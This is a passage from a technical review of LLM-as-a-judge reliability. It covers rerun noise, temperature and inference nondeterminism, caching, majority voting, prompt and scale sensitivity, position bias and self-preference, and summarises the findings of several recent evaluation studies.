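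An evaluator can also avoid the ceiling by making a narrower claim. If a leaderboard is meant only to report one named judge's preferences, those preferences are part of what is measured and don't count as error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated marks for learners' English. With four wordings and three judges, reliability was 0.93 if the judges were treated as stand-ins for any competent model, and 0.98 if those three judges were treated as the instrument itself. The higher figure is legitimate for the narrower claim, but that claim no longer applies if the judges are replaced, and most readers of a leaderboard want the broader one.

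Kishore's simulation also shows that a few judges provide little information about judges in general. The estimated variance in strictness among its three judges was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

With a single judge, the variance has no separate component for the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested KR-20, a popular coefficient that measures how consistently the parts of a test rank whatever the test scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and made errors on 4.7 per cent of the points. Its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for perfect verdicts. In a simulation with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad, because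 the answers may have been similar in quality.

### Reliable scores that are wrong

Every coefficient here measures whether an evaluation's results would match those of another evaluation of the same kind. If all the judges share a mistake, it counts as part of the models' quality. Favouring longer answers is the obvious candidate for such a mistake. On the three public item sets, Anand found that answer length explained 13 to 17 per cent of the variance among the systems. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer answer can be better.

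Kishore built a preference for length into the simulated judges to see which checks would catch it. The judges' reliability was high, and their agreement with the simulated human raters met all the usual standards. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between the judges' and human raters' scores with the length of each response. Real judges can also be both consistent and biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that judges whose verdicts were stable when repeated often had a severe position bias.

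In Anand's SummEval data, adding judges and items improved reliability more than accuracy. Going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised the reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau, on which 1 is perfect agreement) only from 0.60 to 0.71. The last few increases in judges and items did not improve the correlation. Across all the designs, the judges recovered 23 to 32 per cent of the experts' top three systems, compared with the 19 per cent expected from guessing.

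## The same judge giving different verdicts on the same answers

*Rerun noise* is variation in a judge's verdicts when the answers, their order, the instructions, the settings and the model version all stay the same. In Anand's breakdown of a score, rerun noise is the residual.

The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the average share of pairs of reruns that give different verdicts on an item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) calculates it from ten reruns. If the judge picks answer A seven times and answer B three times, the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs, so the item's flip rate is 47 per cent. If only one of the ten verdicts differs from the rest, the flip rate is 20 per cent.

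Position bias is a separate problem, because swapping the two answers changes what the judge reads. A judge that always picked the first answer would be useless but have a flip rate of zero. In a trial with 80 questions, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare two Gemini models' answers ten times in each order. The flip rate was 2.86 per cent in one order and 2.89 per cent in the other, and the same model won overall every time. One of the two models was clearly stronger, so the trial could have missed a position bias that matters only between closely matched models.

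Replacing the judge with a newer version can have a larger effect than rerunning the same version. On Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about five of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, while two reruns of the same version disagreed on about two pairs.

### How chance enters a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

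$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the judge is about to write its verdict, and "A" scores one unit more than "B". At a temperature of 1, it writes "A" 73 per cent of the time, and two reruns differ 39 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it writes "A" 88 per cent of the time and two reruns differ 21 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it always writes "A". Many judges also explain their reasoning before they give a verdict, so a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion.

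Evaluators sometimes leave the judge's sampling randomness on by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the software for a safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute, in which a language model marks each answer as pass or fail. The software never set a temperature, so the provider's default of 1 applied. Among answers near the pass/fail boundary, disagreement on a single item reached about 50 per cent over 20 runs. Even when Tamba made the judge always pick the top-scoring token, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. Because these items were borderline, the result does not show how many safety verdicts would flip in general.

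Some newer models do not allow a temperature of zero. According to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated homework grading, used GPT-5 models that require a temperature of at least 1. It graded the work of 23 students five times with each model. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, never changed the confidence labels on its grades, while GPT-5 changed 7.9 per cent of them and GPT-5 mini 9.7 per cent. With GPT-5 mini, one student's total varied by 6.5 points. The models differ in more than temperature, so the comparison cannot prove that temperature caused the variation.

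### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so identical scores would produce identical text. But on a shared server, the scores vary slightly. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this variation to the order in which computers add numbers.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. If it adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, rounding removes the 0.1 and the result is 0. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model's scores come from many long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

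A server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*. To keep the graphics chip busy, the software splits up sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. The rounding in one user's request then depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This usually makes no difference to the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can put the other one ahead, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. Engineers often blamed the variation on the chip's parallel parts finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit.

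To see how often this happens, the company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to finish a job that took the standard software 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this fix to SGLang, the group's program for running models. Evaluators can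 therefore get repeatable verdicts from an open model on their own machines, but if a company serves the judge, only the company can apply the fix.

Ayyagari lists two more likely causes that a customer cannot check. The first is that many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and on some servers the other requests in a batch may affect which subnetworks are used. The Qwen3 model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, and its replies became identical once the sums were fixed, so routing among experts does not always add noise. The second is that companies spread requests across different generations of hardware.

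Several companies may serve the same open model when it is used as a judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) ran three open judges four times each through a service that routes requests to various providers. Agreement with human graders varied least for Gemma 4 31B (a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points), for which one provider handled about 93 per cent of requests. It varied most for DeepSeek V4 Flash (2.4 points), which ten providers served. Three judges are too few to establish a link between the mix of providers and the variation, and Grayzel did not test one provider at a time.

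Lowering the temperature makes some judges' scores much more consistent but has little effect on others. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five judges score a company chatbot's answers ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. At 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores almost stopped varying, and GPT-4o's varied clearly less than at 1. Scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were hardly more consistent at 0, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more.

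Noisy scores can still produce a stable ranking if the answers are far enough apart. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies for flattery and undue agreement, five times each. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended levels at every temperature. The replies were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that temperature had almost no effect on the average error when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions, although individual marks can change without changing the average error.

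### Four judges and ten reruns

Ayyagari, who works at Google, measured how much noise remains at temperature zero on three common tests. Ten models answered the questions once, and four judges, all run on Google's cloud platform, assessed the stored answers ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judges compared each answer with one from an old GPT-4 baseline, and the baseline's answer always came first. On MT-Bench, they marked each answer out of ten. A flip there means that the lead between two models on a question changed.

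| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval | Flip rate on MT-Bench (opening questions) | Average MT-Bench mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5 per cent, an average of 39.6 per cent of the pairs of reruns disagreed, and multiplying the two percentages gives the overall flip rate of 4.9 per cent. Half of these unstable comparisons split seven to three or closer. Ayyagari treats them as close calls, though an ambiguous question could also make verdicts vary.

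The judges differed in how many comparisons they gave inconsistent verdicts on. Within those comparisons, the rate of disagreement was similar for every judge, at between 34 and 40 per cent of pairs of reruns. Ayyagari concludes that stability is a property of the judge, but it also depends on the material being judged. Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9 per cent in the trial with two Gemini models and 0.13 per cent against the old GPT-4 baseline. The Gemini trial also asked for verdicts in a looser format, which may explain some of the difference. Lau found that Haiku's scores varied even at temperature zero, which also suggests that its low flip rate does not carry over to every task.

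The format of the reply can also affect whether a judge gives a usable verdict. In the trial, about 24 per cent of Gemini's replies contained no usable verdict because the judge got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space. Ayyagari had restricted Gemini to the least reasoning the platform allows, which probably made the problem worse. Forcing the reply into a fixed structure almost eliminated the failures.

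### Why the rankings barely moved

In all ten reruns, Gemini's top model, top three and top five on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval stayed the same. A flip rate of 5 per cent has little effect on a win rate because the changes in either direction mostly cancel out. If a judge picks one answer with probability $p$ and never declares a tie, two reruns differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single verdict. For a flip rate $F$ and $n$ questions, the standard error of a win rate due to rerun noise is therefore

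$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0494}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The ordinary standard error for 500 questions at a win rate of 50 per cent, which includes luck in the choice of questions, is 2.2 points.

Rerun noise can still reverse the order of two nearly equal models. With Gemini as the judge, two Llama models had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 per cent. The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for the gap between them, so a rerun should reverse their order about 36 per cent of the time. The order reversed in four of the ten reruns.

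The other judges' rankings changed more. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51 to 62 per cent of pairs of reruns, depending on how ties are broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53 per cent. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36 per cent, because the models in fifth and sixth place were almost tied and a few flipped verdicts were enough to swap them.

Averaging helps less when a result depends on every verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes a stage only if it satisfies every relevant point on a checklist, so one changed rating can turn a pass into a fail. If a checklist had 20 points and the judge had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing each one on a given run, a sound submission would fail about a third of the time.

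A ranking that stays the same in every rerun may still depend on which questions were chosen. To measure this, Ayyagari drew new sets of 500 questions at random from the original 500, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and used one of the judge's ten verdicts for each question. Ayyagari made 20,000 such draws and counted two neighbouring models as unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95 per cent of them. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking of ten models were unresolved on Arena-Hard.

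| Judge | Only the questions vary | Only the verdicts vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Accounting for rerun noise as well as variation in questions left at most one more pair unresolved. Most neighbours on this leaderboard would therefore remain unresolved even if the judge never changed its verdict, and only more questions would help. The exact counts depend on these ten models.

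### Disagreement between judges

Changing the judge altered the ranking of models much more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, two reruns of Gemini put about one of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, but Gemini disagreed with Sonnet 4.5 on about eight pairs and with Sonnet 4.6 on about 13. The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval, where rank correlations between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. A length limit cut off about 13 per cent of the Arena-Hard answers, and some of the disagreement there may come from judges treating incomplete answers differently.

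Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten reruns, but only eight held in every rerun with every judge. In three of the seven failures, different judges favoured different models. In two, a judge's verdict changed between reruns, and in the other two, every judge preferred the model Ayyagari expected to lose. Ayyagari chose these 15 comparisons, so the failures can't be used to estimate how many published rankings would fail.

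### Noisier judges and closer answers

Other studies report more rerun noise, partly because they used higher temperatures or harder comparisons. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. The average flip rate was 13.6 per cent. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so a split of seven to three counts as 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent by Ayyagari's definition. If ties were rare, the average flip rate by Ayyagari's definition would be between 14 and 24 per cent.

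As in Ayyagari's data, the flips were concentrated on certain items. The flip rate averaged 2.9 per cent on 14 questions and 23.6 per cent on the other 15. At temperature zero, the overall rate fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the main results include position bias as well as rerun noise.

The pointwise scores that Yagubyan's judges gave the same answer also varied, typically by about 0.6 points from run to run. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores is very weak evidence of which answer is better.

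Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each on several tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This correction matters because two judges that both pass 95 per cent of answers at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8.

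No judge reached that level on the two tasks in the table.

| Judge | Is a summary factually consistent? | Which of two MT-Bench conversations is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of the MT-Bench comparisons. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency.

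### Stored replies that hide the noise

Caching can also make a measured flip rate too low. A server or an evaluator's own software may store the reply to a request and return it when an identical request arrives. Ten reruns may then produce ten copies of one verdict, which look like perfect consistency. Partial caching is harder to notice. If stored copies of a single verdict make up 80 per cent of the reruns, both verdicts in a pair are copies 64 per cent of the time and cannot differ, so a true flip rate of 10 per cent would appear as 3.6 per cent.

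Ayyagari did not switch off caching. The platform cannot have stored all the replies, since every judge changed some verdicts, but it may have stored some. The flip rates are therefore minimum estimates. Caching could also explain part of the large difference between Haiku and the other judges.

Evaluators can prevent this by turning off caching where the provider allows it. Otherwise, they can add a different meaningless string to each request, so that no two are identical. The string slightly changes the judge's instructions, and any effect it has becomes part of the measured noise.

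### What repeated voting can and cannot repair

The simplest remedy for rerun noise is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. A few verdicts are enough when the judge has a clear preference. If it picks A 90 per cent of the time, the majority of three verdicts is A 97 per cent of the time. On a close call, where it picks A 60 per cent of the time, three verdicts raise this only to 65 per cent and 11 verdicts to 75 per cent, and it takes about 65 verdicts to reach 95 per cent.

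Yagubyan estimated how many repeats are needed by drawing smaller samples from the 50 verdicts on each question. One verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6 per cent of cases, three matched it in about 90 per cent and 11 in 95 per cent. Eleven is an average over easy and hard questions. The easy ones needed three verdicts to reach 95 per cent, while the hard ones needed 15 to reach 90 per cent and more than 50 to reach 95. For a close call, recording a tie may be more sensible than collecting more verdicts.

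Voting can also bring a judge closer to human opinion. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised their judges' accuracy on factual consistency by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. They also report that switching off random sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Grayzel's judges improved slightly less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the majority of three runs agreed with human graders on 84.7 per cent of proofs, while the individual runs averaged 84.2 per cent. Agreement rose to 88.8 per cent when a proof had to pass all three times. This stricter rule helped because the judge tended to pass bad proofs. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was less lenient, the same rule did slightly worse than a majority vote.

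A majority vote is more likely than a single run to return the judge's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is right 40 per cent of the time on some item, the majority of 11 verdicts is right only 25 per cent of the time. Repeating the judgement also cannot average out the effects of the judge's identity and instructions because, as Kishore notes, these are the same in every run.

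These lasting differences between judges can be much larger than rerun noise. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score the same answers ten times, then compared it with two other judges. Even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between judges. They describe the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the variance was roughly five to 17 times larger.

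Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for any published leaderboard, so that readers know how noisy the judge is. Anand, who wanted the most reliable ranking for a fixed budget, found that one verdict per answer was the best use of the money. Five reruns give a fairly good estimate of a judge's average flip rate across a test but reveal little about any single item. Even if all five verdicts on an item agree, the chance of the opposite verdict on another run could still be as high as 40 per cent.

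## Changing the judge's instructions or the judge itself

Rerun noise occurs even when nothing about the judge changes. Scores also vary when evaluators change the judge's task, for example by altering the wording of its instructions, the rating scale or the reply format, or when they replace the judge with another model or a newer version. The effect on a leaderboard depends on whether the change makes the judge stricter with every model or only with some.

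*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effects of changing the judge's instructions and of changing the judge on HarmBench, a safety test of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered each request once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked the answers as harmful or not under 12 versions of the instructions, which all defined harm the same way. The table gives the percentage of answers it marked harmful under three of those versions.

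| Model | Check each claim, wording 1 | Check each claim, wording 2 | Judge the answer as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3 | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Under wording 2, the judge marks more of every model's answers as harmful than under wording 1, but the ranking stays the same. A company that accepts at most 15 per cent harmful answers would still accept DeepSeek V3 under wording 1 and reject it under wording 2. In the last column, GLM-5's rate is 6.1 points lower than under wording 2 and Sonnet's is 1.9 points lower, so the two models change places in the ranking. The swap depends on a gap of 1.8 points, or about seven answers.

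Real changes usually mix the two effects. When the instructions changed from wording 1 to wording 2, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 grew from 10 to 28 points, although no model changed rank.

### Wording, scales and leniency

Across all 12 versions, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. The average range for the six models was 13.4 points. Zhang set out to compare two structures (checking each claim or judging the whole answer) and two ways of addressing the judge (as an expert or neutrally), but these affected the rate less than small differences in phrasing, which alone moved a model's rate by 10.8 points on average.

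Most of this variation came from requests about copyrighted text. The harmful rate on those 100 requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The wording seems to matter most when people could reasonably disagree about the verdict, such as whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare against, so the study cannot show which wording is best.

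The rating scale can matter as much as the wording. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four different scales, then converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings on the −3 to 3 scale came out 0.31 points higher than human ratings on average. The judges probably read 0 as "neutral" and gave it to harmless sentences, and the conversion turned those 0s into 4s. Switching between the other three scales moved the average by only 0.07 points.

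In a second task, the same ten models checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort, accuracy stayed between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent, but the judges made different kinds of mistakes. With short instructions, 81.3 per cent of their errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with 52.4 per cent with long, detailed instructions. These percentages are based on only about 20 errors per combination. For most items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the judges' near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so any mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

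They conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variance. This is true for the exam answers, but on toxicity the choice of scale had a larger average effect (0.19 points, against 0.15 for the choice of model). Changing the reasoning effort switched 13.5 per cent of verdicts on the 47 most disputed exam answers without making the judges more accurate or more lenient. Rerunning the judges with the same settings might have switched about as many, but neither they nor Zhang did this for comparison.

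### Yorke's comparison with unchanged reruns

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured both kinds of change on the same material. GPT-4.1 compared stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard 2.0 questions. Yorke varied three parts of its instructions:

- the criteria, which were either Arena-Hard's own or a set that put accuracy first;
- the reply, which either explained the judge's reasoning before the verdict or gave only the verdict;
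- the description of the task, which was either absent or told the judge that the question came from a coding task.

These choices make eight setups. Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all on one day, at temperature zero, with the same dated version of GPT-4.1.

Yorke scored Arena-Hard's five verdicts from −2 (o3-mini much better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini much better). GPT-4.1 mini wins a question if the average score over the two orders is above zero, loses if it is below zero, and ties if it is zero. The total score converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level.

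The three unchanged runs of the default setup scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2 per cent of outcomes changed between any two of them. Of the 105 questions that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2 per cent of outcomes went from a win to a loss or the reverse.

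With so much rerun noise, a simple count of changed outcomes would exaggerate the effect of new instructions. Yorke therefore subtracts the average flip rate of the two setups:

$$\text{excess} = F_{AB} - \frac{F_{AA} + F_{BB}}{2}.$$

Here $F_{AB}$ is the share of outcomes that differ between a run of setup A and a run of setup B, and $F_{AA}$ and $F_{BB}$ are the shares that differ between reruns of A and between reruns of B. For the verdict-only setup, this gives 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points.

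The formula works because two setups that give every outcome the same probability disagree with each other exactly as often as repeated runs of either one do. If a question has outcome $k$ with probability $p_k$ under A and $q_k$ under B, its expected excess is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical. A change in consistency therefore also produces an excess. For example, if A is equally likely to produce a win or a tie and B always produces a tie, the excess is 25 points.

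| Setup | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that differ between its own reruns | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
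| Verdict only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

Putting accuracy first hardly changed the total, but it changed more outcomes than rerun noise can explain. The coding description was false for the 247 maths questions, where its excess over rerun noise was 5.5 points. On the coding questions, the excess was 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Only 26.4 per cent of the questions kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

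When the judge gave only a verdict, the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. These instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for mistakes, so it had less information for telling similar answers apart. Position bias may have added to the ties, because a judge that picks whichever answer comes first in both orders produces an average score of zero, which counts as a tie. Yorke's tie rates do not separate these causes. The verdict-only setups were also much more consistent when rerun, perhaps because there was no written reasoning to vary between runs, though more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

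Yorke could check the answers to one question, a programming problem on which GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed all three. In an earlier set of runs in May, the default judge gave a clear win to the failing program. The accuracy-first instructions reversed the verdict, but so did rerunning the default judge unchanged in August.

A one-point change in the total can change a model's rank when scores are close. Yorke scored the three default runs by Arena-Hard's own method, alongside Arena-Hard's published judgments of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, and several models near it were within about two points of one another. Yorke did not rejudge the other models, so the results leave out the noise that doing so would add.

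The 21.2 per cent is far above the flip rates that Ayyagari found for other judges on Arena-Hard, which were all below 6 per cent. Yorke suggests several reasons:

- Yorke chose two models that were almost level, which produces many close calls.
- Each outcome combines two verdicts. If each had a 10 per cent chance of changing, at least one would change 19 per cent of the time.
- A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other count as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowers the rate only to 19.3 per cent.
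- The judge explained its reasoning first. The verdict-only setups, with 2 to 7 per cent, are close to Ayyagari's figures, so this may matter most.

Replacing the judge can also change many outcomes while barely changing the total. In the May runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total differed from GPT-4.1's by only 0.18 points, but its outcomes differed on 38.3 per cent of the questions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the total by 4 points and changed 35 per cent of the outcomes. Yorke ran these two judges only once, so how much their own results vary between runs is unknown.

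### Which answer comes first

The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* differed widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured it as the distance between 50 per cent and the share of verdicts that go to the answer in one position. On MT-Bench questions, it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen3 8B, which chose the same position about 69 per cent of the time. Qwen3 8B still had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 despite a bias of 12.5 points.

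An average can hide position bias, because a judge that favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half would score zero. Norman and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers and counted how many verdicts changed. The median for 16 judges was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder test whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o mini changed 12.7 per cent of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0 per cent on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer on JudgeBench. Some of these verdicts would also have changed on a rerun with the answers in the same order.

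A judge's overall quality also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 for agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

Evaluators who have each pair judged in both orders, as in Arena-Hard, can average the verdicts or count a win only if both agree. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose answer A 70 per cent of the time, and position bias raises this to 95 per cent when A comes first and lowers it to 24 per cent when A comes second. The average is about 59 per cent. Averaging keeps the bias from favouring either model, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to nine, so the evaluator needs more items to detect it. Showing each pair once, in a random order, requires half as many judgements and is also fair on average, but the random order adds noise to the result.

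### Judges that prefer their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Bias of this kind is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from justified preference by comparing the judge's marks for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead uses questions with known answers. In its tests, stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified.

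A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without being biased, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference.

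Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control. Judges differed widely. On MMLU questions that the judge had answered wrongly, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers 0.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, while Qwen2.5 72B favoured its own 19.3 points more. The control may also remove some real bias, because any preference for a whole model family cancels out if the substitute answer comes from a related model.

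*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias on open questions using pairs of answers treated as equal in quality because their marks from two outside judges differed by no more than 0.25 out of ten. It compared how often a judge chose its own answer from these pairs with a baseline that excluded its answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased. The outside judges were also language models, and their marks had a rank correlation of 0.66, so the paired answers may not have been equally good. Having the judge compare the answers on several separate qualities reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

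On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other judges did.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging. This avoids direct self-preference, although models from different families may still share training data. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used exam answers only from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were cases where it accepted a wrong answer. They suggest that it is biased towards models from the same company, but it might simply be lenient. Answers from a second company's models would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

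### Newer versions of the same judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate, comparing four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Accuracy clearly improved only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, rising from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent on LLMBar, a test of misleading answers, and by less on Chatbot Arena votes. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

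The stronger judges had less position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 per cent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12 to 15 per cent of the MiniMax models'. The newest MiniMax release was at the top of that range.

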